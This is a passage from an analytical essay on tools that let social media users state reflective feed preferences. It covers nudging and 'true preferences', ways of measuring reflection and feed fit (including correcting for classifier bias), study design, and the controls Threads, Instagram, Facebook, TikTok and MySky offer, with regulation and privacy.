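Brown replies that this is a normal way to find out what one wants. People learn about themselves from parents, friends and colleagues, so an answer is not false just because the question came from outside. How the person responds matters more. House treated her recommendations as a reason to think, whereas someone who simply accepted them would be letting the software decide.

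This reply works better for a colleague than for a platform, because the colleague gains nothing if the lawyer becomes a painter, while a platform earns more if Alice decides that she loves whatever keeps her watching. Her approval afterwards can't settle the matter, for the reason Pettigrew discusses. It would count for more if she had agreed beforehand to try something new, knew what had prompted the change and could still get her old feed back.

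### Who decides what someone really wants?

A platform can use the distinction between what people do and what they really want as an excuse to overrule them. It could hide the game clips that Alice keeps choosing and tell her that it is serving her true preferences. Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, describes nudging as "means paternalism", because it steers people towards better ways of satisfying their own preferences. Nudging is only as good as the nudger's knowledge of those preferences. Software that infers motives from screenshots could make the nudger more confident without improving that knowledge.

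The journal article *What I Really, Really Want* responds to three objections critics raise against nudges of this kind: that true preferences do not exist, that outsiders cannot know them reliably, and that they could not justify a nudge anyway. It argues that these objections go too far, because they would also undermine the ordinary ideas of autonomy and authenticity. A Justice Everywhere blog post about the article, also titled *What I Really, Really Want*, adds that people who fail to act on their commitments are not leading the life they want, and it defends nudging them when those failures are predictable.

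That reply is most convincing when people choose the help themselves, because then nobody is forcing someone else's idea of a good life on them. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits and kept using them until the experiment ended. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

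But choosing a limit in advance leaves open what should happen when someone wants to remove it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who asks an AI assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. Obeying would make the original request useless, while refusing would put the person's earlier preference ahead of their current one.

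A feed could handle this with a delay. Alice could cancel her request for science whenever she liked, but the change would take effect the next morning. Her request would stay in place through a tired evening of game clips, and if she had really changed her mind, she would have to wait only one night.

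## Measuring reflection and how well a feed fits

Even with a one-night delay on changes to her request, Alice and the people who built the tool would need to know whether it was helping her.

Whether a reflective alignment tool works depends on whether it made the user think about what they want, whether the feed matches what they asked for, whether they still endorse the feed later, and whether their life is going any better. A tool can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest. A user might think hard about their feed and then get one that doesn't match what they asked for. They might type the first thing that comes to mind and get exactly that. They might love a science feed in January and resent it by March, or keep liking it but sleep no better. Studies of feed tools tend to measure one or two of these outcomes and discuss the result as if it covered the others.

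### Counting edits

Software can log every change people make to their preferences, so edits are the easiest sign of reflection to collect. Compass users made many more edits than the comparison group did.

But suppose Alice edits her science preference 12 times in a week. She may be working out what she means by science. She may be confused, and keep rewording the request because the wrong clips keep coming. Or she may be tapping an answer only because there is a question on the screen. If she makes no edits at all, she may have forgotten the tool or be content with her feed.

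The comparison group in the Compass study made only one change to their preferences between them, even though most struggled to understand how the software was interpreting those preferences. One told Barua and colleagues, "I sometimes didn't know if I was being too vague in my preferences." The lack of changes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants were content.

The order of a user's edits would be more informative than the total number. If Alice makes fewer edits as her feed improves, she was probably refining a real preference, but probably not if she reverses each edit the next day. Researchers could also estimate compliance by occasionally asking about a clip that plainly doesn't match the user's stated preference. Someone who agrees that a make-up tutorial is science is probably tapping without thinking.

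### Questionnaires about reflection

Researchers can also ask people whether they reflected. Barua and colleagues wrote their own questions, which makes their results hard to compare with anyone else's. Bentvelzen, Niess and colleagues (2021) set out to provide a standard questionnaire in *The Development and Validation of the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory*. They cite a review in which only 30 of 76 papers on designing for reflection clearly defined the term.

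The researchers began with 115 candidate statements, and experts helped them shorten the list. Then 176 people who used tracking technology, such as smartwatches, rated how much they agreed with each remaining statement. To choose the final nine, the researchers used factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to answer in similar ways.

| Part | What the three statements cover |
|---|---|
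| Insight | The system was a wake-up call, changed how the user approaches things, and suggests ways to overcome challenges |
| Exploration | The user enjoys exploring their data, can easily get an overview of it, and can easily review it over the long term |
| Comparison | The user reflects on the data with others, finds it easier to discuss, and thinks about how it relates to other people's |

Users answer each statement from 1 to 7, so totals run from 9 to 63.

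To test the scale, Bentvelzen and colleagues showed 56 people a fictional man's fitness dashboard and asked them to imagine being him. Half saw a standard dashboard, and the others saw one with added questions meant to encourage reflection. The version with questions scored higher, at 46.9 against 42.0 (p = 0.041). In another test, 20 people rated their own tracking technology twice, 14 days apart. The two sets of scores agreed moderately well (0.73, where 1 is perfect), but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.88.

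The dashboard test is weaker than it looks, because participants saw a picture of a stranger's data but rated statements about whether a system has changed the user's life. The result shows that people give higher scores to a screen with thoughtful questions on it, but not that they reflected more.

The scale also suits feeds poorly. Alice could think hard about her feed on her own and still lose up to 18 points for not comparing it with anyone else's. Bentvelzen and colleagues accept that the scale may work best for personal tracking data, and they recommend it for comparing designs in the same setting, not for scoring reflection in absolute terms.

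*Technology which Makes You Think* (Loerakker, Niess and Woźniak, 2024) offers a scale that does not mention data. It also has nine statements, but three of them measure rumination, which means going over something unhappily without resolving it. One reads, "This technology can put me in a negative thought cycle." Feed tools need a measure that separates rumination from useful reflection. A summary showing that Alice watched 60 game clips this week might lead her to change her request, or it might only make her feel bad about herself, and in either case she could truthfully report that it made her think.

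Loerakker and colleagues also used health data to develop their scale, asking 205 people to rate a dashboard from a diet app. Neither questionnaire can detect people who sincerely believe they reflected but didn't. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing what people say they watched with what they did watch. Compass recorded viewing time in half-second steps, so researchers could have asked each person to estimate the share they spent on a given topic. If Alice says she watched a few game clips but the log shows 60, she was less aware of her viewing than she thinks.

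### Reading interviews for reflection

In an interview, people can explain what they thought about and why. Barua and colleagues analysed their interviews by grouping passages from the transcripts into themes. This method can capture things that questionnaires don't cover, but the results depend on the researchers' interpretation, and it doesn't produce a score for comparing groups.

Loerakker and colleagues describe a scheme by Fleck and Fitzpatrick that could make the coding more precise. It has five levels, from plain description to critical reflection. If Alice said "I watched a lot of game clips", that would be description. Explaining that she watches them to put off work would reach a higher level, and changing how she thinks about her evenings would reach a higher one still. Coders could apply these levels to both groups' transcripts, with any mention of the software removed so that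 they don't know which version each person used.

The Compass study missed a chance to measure change in this way. Before it began, the interviewers asked everyone how often they actively thought about what they wanted to see in their feeds, but neither guide for the final interviews included the question. Asking it at the start may also have prompted some reflection in the comparison group, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

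### Asking people to judge the feed

The most direct way to find out whether a feed fits is to ask its user. Popowski and colleagues asked users to rate individual posts and to choose between whole feeds shown side by side.

Researchers can use ratings of individual posts to find out which ones went wrong, but these ratings can miss problems with the mix. Alice might give high marks to each of 20 astronomy clips and still find the feed monotonous. Comparing two feeds side by side lets her judge the mix, but her choice doesn't show what was wrong with the feed she rejected. The feed she prefers at first sight may also become tiresome after a week.

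The choice also requires more participants, because each person gives 40 ratings but makes only one choice. Using simulations, Popowski and colleagues estimated that they needed about 120 people per group for the ratings and 200 for the choice to have a 90% chance of detecting the effects they expected.

### Comparing a feed with an ideal order

If Alice puts some clips in her ideal order, researchers can measure how closely a feed follows it. One suitable measure is *rank-biased overlap*, which *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) applies to the similar task of comparing search results with an ideal ranking. It gives more weight to the top of the list:

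RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d)

Here *d* is the depth of the comparison, counted in places from the top of each list. *A(d)* is the share of clips the two lists have in common down to that depth. The number *p*, between 0 and 1, is the chance that the viewer goes on to the next clip.

Suppose Alice's ideal order is a volcano clip, then a physics lecture, then a history clip. Feeds A and B each contain two of these three, plus a game clip.

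| Depth | Ideal | Feed A | Agreement | Feed B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volcano | Volcano | 1 | Game | 0 |
| 2 | Lecture | Lecture | 1 | Volcano | 1/2 |
| 3 | History | Game | 2/3 | Lecture | 2/3 |

With *p* at 0.5, the weights for the three depths are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Feed A scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.83, and feed B scores 0 + 0.125 + 0.083 = 0.21. The share of matching clips would not distinguish them, because it is two-thirds for both.

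Even a perfect match would score only 0.875 here, because the calculation stops after the third position in the ranking. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) points out that a score calculated this way is a lower bound, since any agreement further down would add to it.

When *p* is 0.5, the average viewer sees two clips, but someone watching short videos may see 50, which corresponds to a *p* of 0.98. The first three depths would then carry only about 6% of the total weight, so Alice would have to rank dozens of clips to produce a useful score. She may also have no preference between two of them. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that the way researchers handle such ties can change scores substantially.

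Rank-biased overlap also doesn't measure how bad the wrong clips are. A dull science clip and a disturbing one lower the score equally if neither is on Alice's list.

### When software marks its own work

People can't rate thousands of clips, so researchers often have software judge which ones match. Its mistakes distort the result. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the true matches and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. The share it reports is:

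0.8 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share)

If 20% of the clips in a feed truly match, the classifier labels 16% + 8% = 24% as matches. If 50% truly match, it labels 40% + 5% = 45% as matches. A real difference of 30 percentage points therefore appears as 21.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to reverse this distortion with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the example, researchers would subtract 0.1 from the reported share and divide by 0.7, which turns 45% back into 50%. To learn the error rates, they need a sample that people have labelled by hand, and it may need to be large. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the range of uncertainty to ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled items.

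The correction fails if the classifier makes different mistakes in different feeds, which is likely when the same software also chooses the clips. For example, if it labels clips about the history of gaming as history, it will fetch more of them for Alice and count each one as a success. In the last row below, this raises the rate of false matches to 25%.

| Feed (invented figures) | True share | False matches among the rest | Reported share |
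|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| Better feed | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Feed chosen by the classifier, no better | 20% | 25% | 36% |

The tool appears to have improved the feed by 12 points, but it has achieved nothing.

The appendix to the Compass paper describes how the researchers counted matches. They used one classifier to judge both groups' feeds because the two versions of their software classified videos slightly differently. A video counted as wanted if its similarity score was above 0.370 for at least one of the "See More" preferences the person had at the end of that session.

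Using one classifier to evaluate both groups' feeds was fairer than using two, but the evaluation was still circular because that classifier worked in much the same way as the one that steered the feeds. Compass kept simulating views until its own software found enough matches, and it did this far more often than the baseline. Its feeds are therefore more likely to contain videos that this kind of classifier wrongly counts as matches.

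Using the preferences from the end of the session also means that clips can count as matches even if they appeared before the user asked for them. If Alice watches five clips about the Beatles and then accepts a suggestion to see more, all five count. Compass users added 18 of their 80 preferences from within the feed. People in the baseline group also wrote preferences in response to what they had seen, so it is unclear how much the problem favoured Compass.

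Videos counted as unwanted if they scored above 0.370, but the filters in both versions required a higher score to remove them. The "Avoid" figures therefore mostly count borderline cases, which Barua and colleagues acknowledge is why the figures were not close to zero.

Their labelled test can't be used to correct for any of this. In that test, the classifier wrongly flagged 14 of the 316 non-matching pairs (4.4%). But each pair involved only one preference, and participants wrote about seven "See More" preferences each. If the errors were independent, an irrelevant video would have a 27% chance of matching at least one of the seven. Yet the classifier flagged only 20.3% of all videos in the baseline feeds, so its error rate there must have been lower. The test deliberately included many close calls, which are rarer in a real feed.

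Compass may still have improved people's feeds. The measured difference was large, and a classifier that misses many true matches can understate an improvement. To find the real size of the improvement, the researchers would need to ask participants to label a random sample of videos from each group's feeds.

### Asking again later

To measure whether Alice still endorses her feed, researchers could show her a sample of clips she watched a month ago and ask whether she is glad she did. They could also show her the request she made then and ask whether she would make it again.

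After the Compass study ended, participants looked back at videos from their own feeds, but the researchers asked only whether each video was relevant to a preference. If they had also asked whether participants were glad to have seen each video, the answers would have given some evidence of later endorsement.

Delayed ratings also have weaknesses. Alice will remember some clips better than others, and a clip that relaxed her on a hard day may look worthless a month later. The feed may also have changed her tastes, in which case her approval would partly reflect its influence. Researchers would learn more by asking her both right after a session and a month later. If her ratings fall, she may have judged the clips on impulse the first time or changed her mind since.

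### Whether life goes better

Researchers usually measure wellbeing with short questionnaires. The WHO-5, for example, asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up feeling rested, and found their daily life interesting. It is not very sensitive to changes in a feed, because work, health and family affect the answers far more than the order of posts does. Any effect of the feed is likely to be small, and only a very large study could detect it.

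The nearest thing to such a study is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or get one of five alternative rankings for up to about five months. The whole study ran for six months around the 2024 American election. Some rankings, for example, promoted more constructive posts, and another added news from reliable sources.

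The new rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing. They slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations. But people's reports of their experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. These reports covered the previous two weeks and included whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and one that replaced some political posts with others that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two rankings may have pushed out posts people valued.

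Even with expert involvement, these rankings did well on one measure and badly on another. The experiment also can't show whether reflective preference tools work, because the researchers chose the goals themselves instead of asking users what they wanted from their feeds.

### Small groups, new tools and helpful participants

Studies of tools that do ask are much smaller. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. By this rule, groups of seven or eight, as in the Compass study, can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group.

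The studies are also short. Nobody in the Bonsai study by El Malki and colleagues used the system for more than 25 days. Goyal and colleagues say people tried Pilot too briefly for their study to show whether preferences drift, or whether people would get used to the controls or adopt them. People may explore a tool eagerly because it is new and then forget it. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking.

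Participants may also try to produce the result researchers seem to want, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Barua and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the baseline group believe they were also using Compass. But people who keep seeing questions about what they want from a feed can easily guess what the study is about. Participants also received $80, so their use of the tool during the study doesn't show that they would keep using it without payment.

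### What a stronger study would look like

A better study would randomly assign people to several groups and follow them for at least six months.

| Group | Is the feed steered towards their preferences? | How do the preferences change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | No | Not applicable |
| Settings page | Yes | The person edits them on a separate page |
| Silent updates | Yes | Software edits them, based on what the person watches |
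| Prompts | Yes | The person answers questions in the feed |

Comparing silent updates with prompts matters most, because it isolates the effect of asking. To keep the comparison fair, the software could pair each person in the silent group with someone in the prompted group, and make as many silent updates for the first person as the second makes through prompts. Asking would have revealed something that behaviour alone did not if the prompted group was happier with their feeds months later, but would have added little if both groups were equally happy.

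Each month, participants would rate a random sample of clips from about four weeks earlier, without knowing which ones the tool had added. They would also answer questions about reflection, rumination and wellbeing, and estimate what they had been watching, for comparison with the log. At the end, the researchers would stop paying them and see who kept the tool.

The field experiment by Stray and colleagues shows how to do much of this. All the feeds, including the unchanged ones, went through the researchers' server with the same half-second delay, so that slower loading would not reveal the new rankings. Everyone kept their normal ranking for at least the first two weeks. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the researchers excluded those who removed it within a week. Nobody's ranking had changed by then, so these removals could not have been a reaction to the new feeds.

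Keeping people to the end was harder. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants, or 40%, answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that the new rankings increased dropout. At that rate, getting 400 final responses in each of the four groups would require starting with 1,000 people per group, or 4,000 in total. People who stop using the tool should stay in the analysis because quitting is one of the results.

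Recruiting participants may be easier on open platforms, where outsiders can change the feed or the app itself. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) argues that researchers can study existing users of these platforms among their usual contacts. This should reduce dropout and spare people from learning an unfamiliar site. Random assignment would also help with the hardest problem in judging these tools, which is that they may change what people want. If people who got prompts ended up with different tastes from those who kept their ordinary feeds, researchers would know the tool caused the difference, but not whether the change was for the better.

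## What platforms offer, and what limits it

Since late 2025, most large social media companies have released or tested tools that let people say what they want from a feed, such as more science, often in ordinary language. The company still decides how long a request stays in effect, how much weight it gets and whether to ask the user about it again.

### Requests that run out

Threads, Meta's rival to X, has a tool called Dear Algo. A person writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days (Meta, 2026). Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

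Reposting could help people who can't find the words for what they want. But these requests are ordinary posts that followers can see, as Social Media Today noted while Threads was testing the tool. Someone might gladly ask for more podcasts in public but feel too awkward to ask for fewer posts about miscarriage. An audience also gives people a reason to ask for what sounds good to others instead of what they want.

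Threads added a private version, Your Algo, on 16 June 2026. Users can make a request last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), a republished TechCrunch article.

Short time limits suit temporary preferences. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta's own examples are temporary, such as seeing more posts during a live basketball game or avoiding talk of a television show until one has watched it. If Alice is ill and wants silly posts for a week, she can ask for them without having to remember to cancel the request. But to keep a request for science posts going for three months, she would have to make it 13 times. Each renewal would let her reconsider, if she noticed that the last request had expired.

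A request may also affect the feed after it ends. Social Media Today suggests that the change could become more permanent if people engage with the posts a request brings in. If Alice read the science posts during those few days, she might keep seeing some of them, but if she was tired that week and ignored them, her feed could go back to games.

### Lists of topics

Instagram's tool, Your Algorithm, shows people a list of topics they seem to like, based on their activity in the app, and lets them add or remove topics. Social Media Today reports that Instagram began testing it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026. Instagram added it to the main feed in June.

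In a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram head Adam Mosseri explained how language models made this possible. Ranking software represents posts as lists of numbers that people can't interpret. But a language model can look at a cluster of similar posts, such as a photo of an actor's outfit and a menswear video by his stylist, and label it "men's fashion".

The list therefore puts Alice's revealed preferences into words. If she finds video games at the top and no science at all, she may start to think about what she wants, as Compass's overview was meant to encourage people to do. However, she can only respond by changing topics, so she can't ask for calmer posts or less time on the app in the evening. Mosseri says Instagram is working on letting users ask for moods, people and types of content. His post doesn't mention any reminder to revisit the list, so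 Alice has to remember it herself.

Facebook's version goes further. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that since October 2026 people have been able to type requests to a chatbot as well as edit topics. The requests affect both the main feed and Reels, and Facebook says recommendations respond immediately. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post, and they can answer in their own words.

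That follow-up question is the closest of these features to in-situ reflection. It also lets people give a reason for disliking a post, which Pilot's simplest buttons did not. But the question appears only after Alice has pressed something, and it is about the post on her screen, so it wouldn't lead her to reconsider a request she made three months ago.

According to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. Some kind of boost makes sense because users have no record of watching a topic they have just added, and predictions based on their behaviour could leave it near the bottom of their feeds.

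Feed drift depends on how the ranking treats the topic when the boost ends. In the earlier three-video example, a weight of 0.9 on Alice's request put the volcano clip first and the game clip last. If the weight later dropped to 0.2, the game clip would return to the top, unless she had watched enough science in the meantime to change the engagement predictions.

### Sliders and typed prompts elsewhere

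TikTok has offered sliders for broad topics, such as sports, travel and humour, since 2024. The "Creative arts" slider, for instance, covers painting, drawing, graphic design and tutorials, so a person can't use it to ask for painting alone. In 2025 TikTok added keyword filters that also catch related words. According to Ammon News, someone who filters out "remodeling" will also stop seeing "renovation".

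YouTube and X have moved towards letting people adjust their feeds by typing requests. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a YouTube experiment called Your Custom Feed, in which people type what they want more or less of. It also reports Elon Musk's promise that X users would be able to adjust their timelines by asking Grok, X's chatbot.

| Tool | How people state a wish | What happens to it |
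|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads) | A public post in their own words | It expires after three days |
| Your Algo (Threads) | A private request for more or less of something | It expires after one, three or seven days |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Adding or removing topics | The topics appear in a list that the user can edit |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Editing topics or typing to a chatbot | A new interest gets extra weight for a limited period |
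| Manage Topics (TikTok) | Sliders and keyword filters | The user can move the sliders again in the settings |

### A feed with its settings on show

None of these tools lets Alice see how much her request counts against everything else in the ranking. By contrast, MySky, a feed for Bluesky, has a link at the top that opens a panel with settings for each stage of the process (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). Jonathan Stray, who led the field experiment on alternative rankings, built MySky with Renée DiResta of Georgetown University.

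At the retrieval stage, users decide where posts come from. In the settings that DiResta and Kramer show, 30% come from accounts the person follows, 20% are posts those accounts liked, 25% match authors and topics the person has liked before, and 25% are popular across the network. Another slider sets how far back to look. The shares must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others, which forces people to make trade-offs, as the coins do in Kim and colleagues' study. These sliders change which posts are available to rank, unlike sliders that only rerank a finished feed.

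The ranking stage scores each post on how engaging it is likely to be and on how constructive it is. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that reasoning, curiosity, compassion and personal experience raise the constructiveness score, while scapegoating, sweeping generalisations and moral outrage lower it, but an angry post can still score well.

The two scores count equally unless the user changes the weights. Suppose one post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.3 for constructiveness, while another scores 0.5 and 0.7. If MySky averages the scores, the second post ranks higher, with 0.60 to the first's 0.55. If Alice changes the weights to 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, the first ranks higher, with 0.70 to 0.54. A final stage lowers the rank of posts that repeat an author or topic.

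AT Protocol's *MySky*, by Stray, describes a panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" that shows where a post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position. A user could check whether a post about games reached them because of their own likes, which would be evidence of their taste, or because it was popular with everyone, which would not.

But Alice couldn't ask MySky for science in her own words. In September 2026, Stray said a language model that would score posts against a written request was "coming soon". For now, Alice can write requests on Facebook, but she can't see the weights it uses. MySky does show her the weights, though she is limited to the qualities its designers chose to measure. DiResta and Kramer acknowledge that those choices aren't neutral, and argue that no algorithm is free of values.

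Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, put the feed's audience at more than 60,000 people a day. That shows demand for the feed, but some of those people may never have adjusted a slider. If so, the designers' starting values still determine what they see.

### Do people use feed controls?

Social Media Today doubts that many people will use Dear Algo. It argues that people complain about algorithms but generally don't bother to change them when they can, and that the option's main value may be the reassurance of having it.

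Using industry evidence, Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use feed controls. When people do use them, their choices match up well with measures of quality and with survey answers about individual posts, so the choices are good evidence about the people who make them.

Low use also makes a control hard to justify in an A/B test. If 2% of people use a control and it makes them visit 5% more often, visits across everyone in the test rise by only 0.1%. Staff could easily miss an improvement that matters a great deal to a small group.

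Tech and Social Cohesion replies to the sceptics with Carroll and colleagues' film study, in which people were more satisfied when they could type requests. The study shows that people like a control when a researcher puts it in front of them for eight minutes, but not that they would look for one in everyday use.

People may also have learned that asking for changes to their feed achieves little. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation about a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked more than 100 times to see less of certain content and kept getting distressing medical posts. This is a single case, but anyone with a similar experience would have good reason to ignore new controls from Facebook.

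### Making a few survey answers go further

Platforms can learn what people prefer by asking a small sample of users about particular posts, without requiring them to open a settings page. Facebook Reels sometimes shows users the question "How well does this video match your interests?" in the feed, and they answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

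Meta (2026) describes users' answers as "extremely sparse". If a platform gets one answer for every 10,000 videos watched, someone who watches 200 videos a day will answer one question every 50 days. That is far too few answers for the software to learn that person's tastes from them alone.

Meta's solution is to train a model on everyone's answers. The model takes the ranking system's existing engagement predictions as inputs and learns which combinations go with high survey ratings. It might find, for example, that people give low ratings to videos they are likely to finish but unlikely to share. It can then estimate how Alice would rate a video even if she has never answered a survey.

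Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the model showed more niche, high-quality videos and increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey-based score that a social media platform added to the last stage of its ranking. In large A/B tests, engagement and retention rose and people saw less low-quality content.

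TikTok has used surveys to reduce unpleasant experiences. *USM* (2024) addresses two problems with relying on the answers. People who respond may differ from those who don't, so one model estimates how likely each person is to submit a survey. Surveys also cover only the videos people were shown, so the system uses a model's predictions in place of answers for other videos. In A/B tests, the rates at which survey respondents called videos sexual or inappropriate fell by 1.44% to 3.9%, and reports and dislikes fell by 1% to 2.27%. These changes are small, but on a very large platform they would affect many people.

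According to Tech and Social Cohesion, Pinterest surveys people about what they find helpful, beautiful or inspiring, and uses the answers to help train its home feed, search results and related suggestions.

Game clips match Alice's interests, so she could honestly give a clip five out of five on Facebook's question and still want fewer of them. A survey about interests can identify videos that people watched without liking, but not videos that they liked and would rather not have watched. To find those, a platform would have to ask people whether they were glad to have spent the time, or whether they wanted more videos like this in their feed.

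A model trained on everyone's answers also works best for people with common tastes. If Alice regrets a kind of clip that most similar viewers enjoy, the model will predict that she enjoys it too.

### Better targeting or more control?

Mosseri argues that recommendation-based feeds are useful but have left people feeling that the experience happens to them. He thinks giving people more control is in Instagram's business interest.

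Critics may still worry about the platforms' business interest. According to Ammon News, custom algorithms give users a feed tailored to their interests and let companies boost engagement by showing people what they are most likely to consume. If a user tells Instagram that she likes astronomy, Instagram can use that to keep her watching.

Using what people ask for can make a feed both more pleasant and more engrossing. Requests contain information that clicks don't. Meta noted in 2022 that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of thing. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back, but also that adding other signals, including surveys, can improve retention further. When a change makes the feed more pleasant and also improves retention, companies and users both want it.

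The interests of platforms and users conflict when someone wants to use the platform less. Suppose Alice decides that twenty minutes a day is enough. A feed that helped her stop would reduce her time on the app, which companies treat as a sign of success. PPC Land, for example, reports that Meta's improvements to recommendations raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. Alice might also become more satisfied, but Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking rarely affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. A test would therefore clearly show the drop in time spent but might not show any gain in satisfaction.

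Meta's *User Control* lists daily time reminders and a sleep mode that stops notifications. But a reminder doesn't change the order of posts, so Alice would still have to put the phone down in the middle of a feed designed to hold her attention.

Ravi Iyer, quoted by Tech and Social Cohesion, says platforms should try to understand what people aspire to, or "what they want to want", and not only what they click on. By that standard, the best test of a commercial platform's control is whether it follows a request that goes against the company's interests. If Alice asks to see less of what she watches most, and the feed still reflects her request a month later, the tool is doing more than improving targeting.

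### When the law protects a choice

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people some rights over how platforms rank posts. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine the order and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, people must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the app where the feed appears. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people.

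These rules don't explicitly specify how long a platform has to respect a user's choice. In 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the alternative. As Tech and Social Cohesion reports, the court required Meta to make the non-profiled option easy to reach and to keep it in place once someone had chosen it. The court called switching people back a "dark pattern", a design that works against the user. The order came from urgent proceedings, which don't settle a dispute for good, and Meta said at the time that it would appeal.

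The principle matters for reflective preferences because a setting that quietly reverts undoes a considered choice. However, it protects only the choice of a feed without profiling. Alice could insist on seeing the newest posts first, but that wouldn't show her more posts about science. DiResta and Kramer point out that newest-first feeds also favour whoever posts most often and make it harder to discover new people.

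It is less clear that the same reasoning would help someone whose request on Threads had expired, because a person who picks seven days knows when the request will end, while the people in the Dutch case had set no end date. Longer-lasting choices would also bring back the problem of outdated requests, so the right to change one's mind at any time is as important as making choices last.

In the United States, a model law drafted by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, would go further. It would require platforms to let people state their preferences clearly and to take "all reasonable steps" to make the feed consistent with them. A regulator would then need to measure whether a feed matched a request, which researchers have found difficult.

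### What a request gives away

Useful requests often reveal private information. A user who writes "Less about dieting, I'm recovering from an eating disorder" helps a language model far more than she would by tapping "not interested", but she also tells the platform something she might not have told her friends.

Private requests on Threads are hidden from other users but not from Meta. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and advertising. If that includes what people type to Facebook's feed chatbot, someone who asked for calmer posts about debt might start seeing advertisements for loans. People who suspect this will probably keep their requests vague, which will make their feeds worse. A firm rule that companies may use feed requests only to rank the feed would remove this reason for being vague.

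Tools from outside the platform also raise a privacy problem. A browser extension that labels each post has to read the whole feed, including posts that friends meant for a small audience. If the extension relies on another company's language model, it may send those posts to that company. The user can agree to this, but the friends who wrote the posts haven't been asked.

### Who lets outside tools in

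Bluesky makes its posts available to outside developers, who have built thousands of feeds. Some cost very little to run. Willison describes one with about 72,000 users that a single developer runs from a gaming PC in a living room, with a $7-a-month server handling traffic from the internet. The feed recommends posts liked by people whose past likes match the user's.

A feed that learns from likes doesn't need software that understands posts. A feed that follows written wishes has to read posts and compare them with what people asked for, which makes it much more expensive to build, even on an open network. Stray estimates that running all of MySky's software, which collects, analyses and indexes every post on the network, would cost thousands of dollars a month. MySky therefore lets other developers use its system so that they don't each have to build their own.

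Closed platforms don't offer this kind of access to the feed, so developers mostly resort to browser extensions, such as Compass and Alexandria, which change the page after the platform has sent it. An extension on Alice's laptop can't reorder the feed in the app on her phone, where she may do most of her scrolling. It can also stop working when the company redesigns the page. The company could also treat Compass's simulated viewing as fake activity and ignore it or suspend her account.
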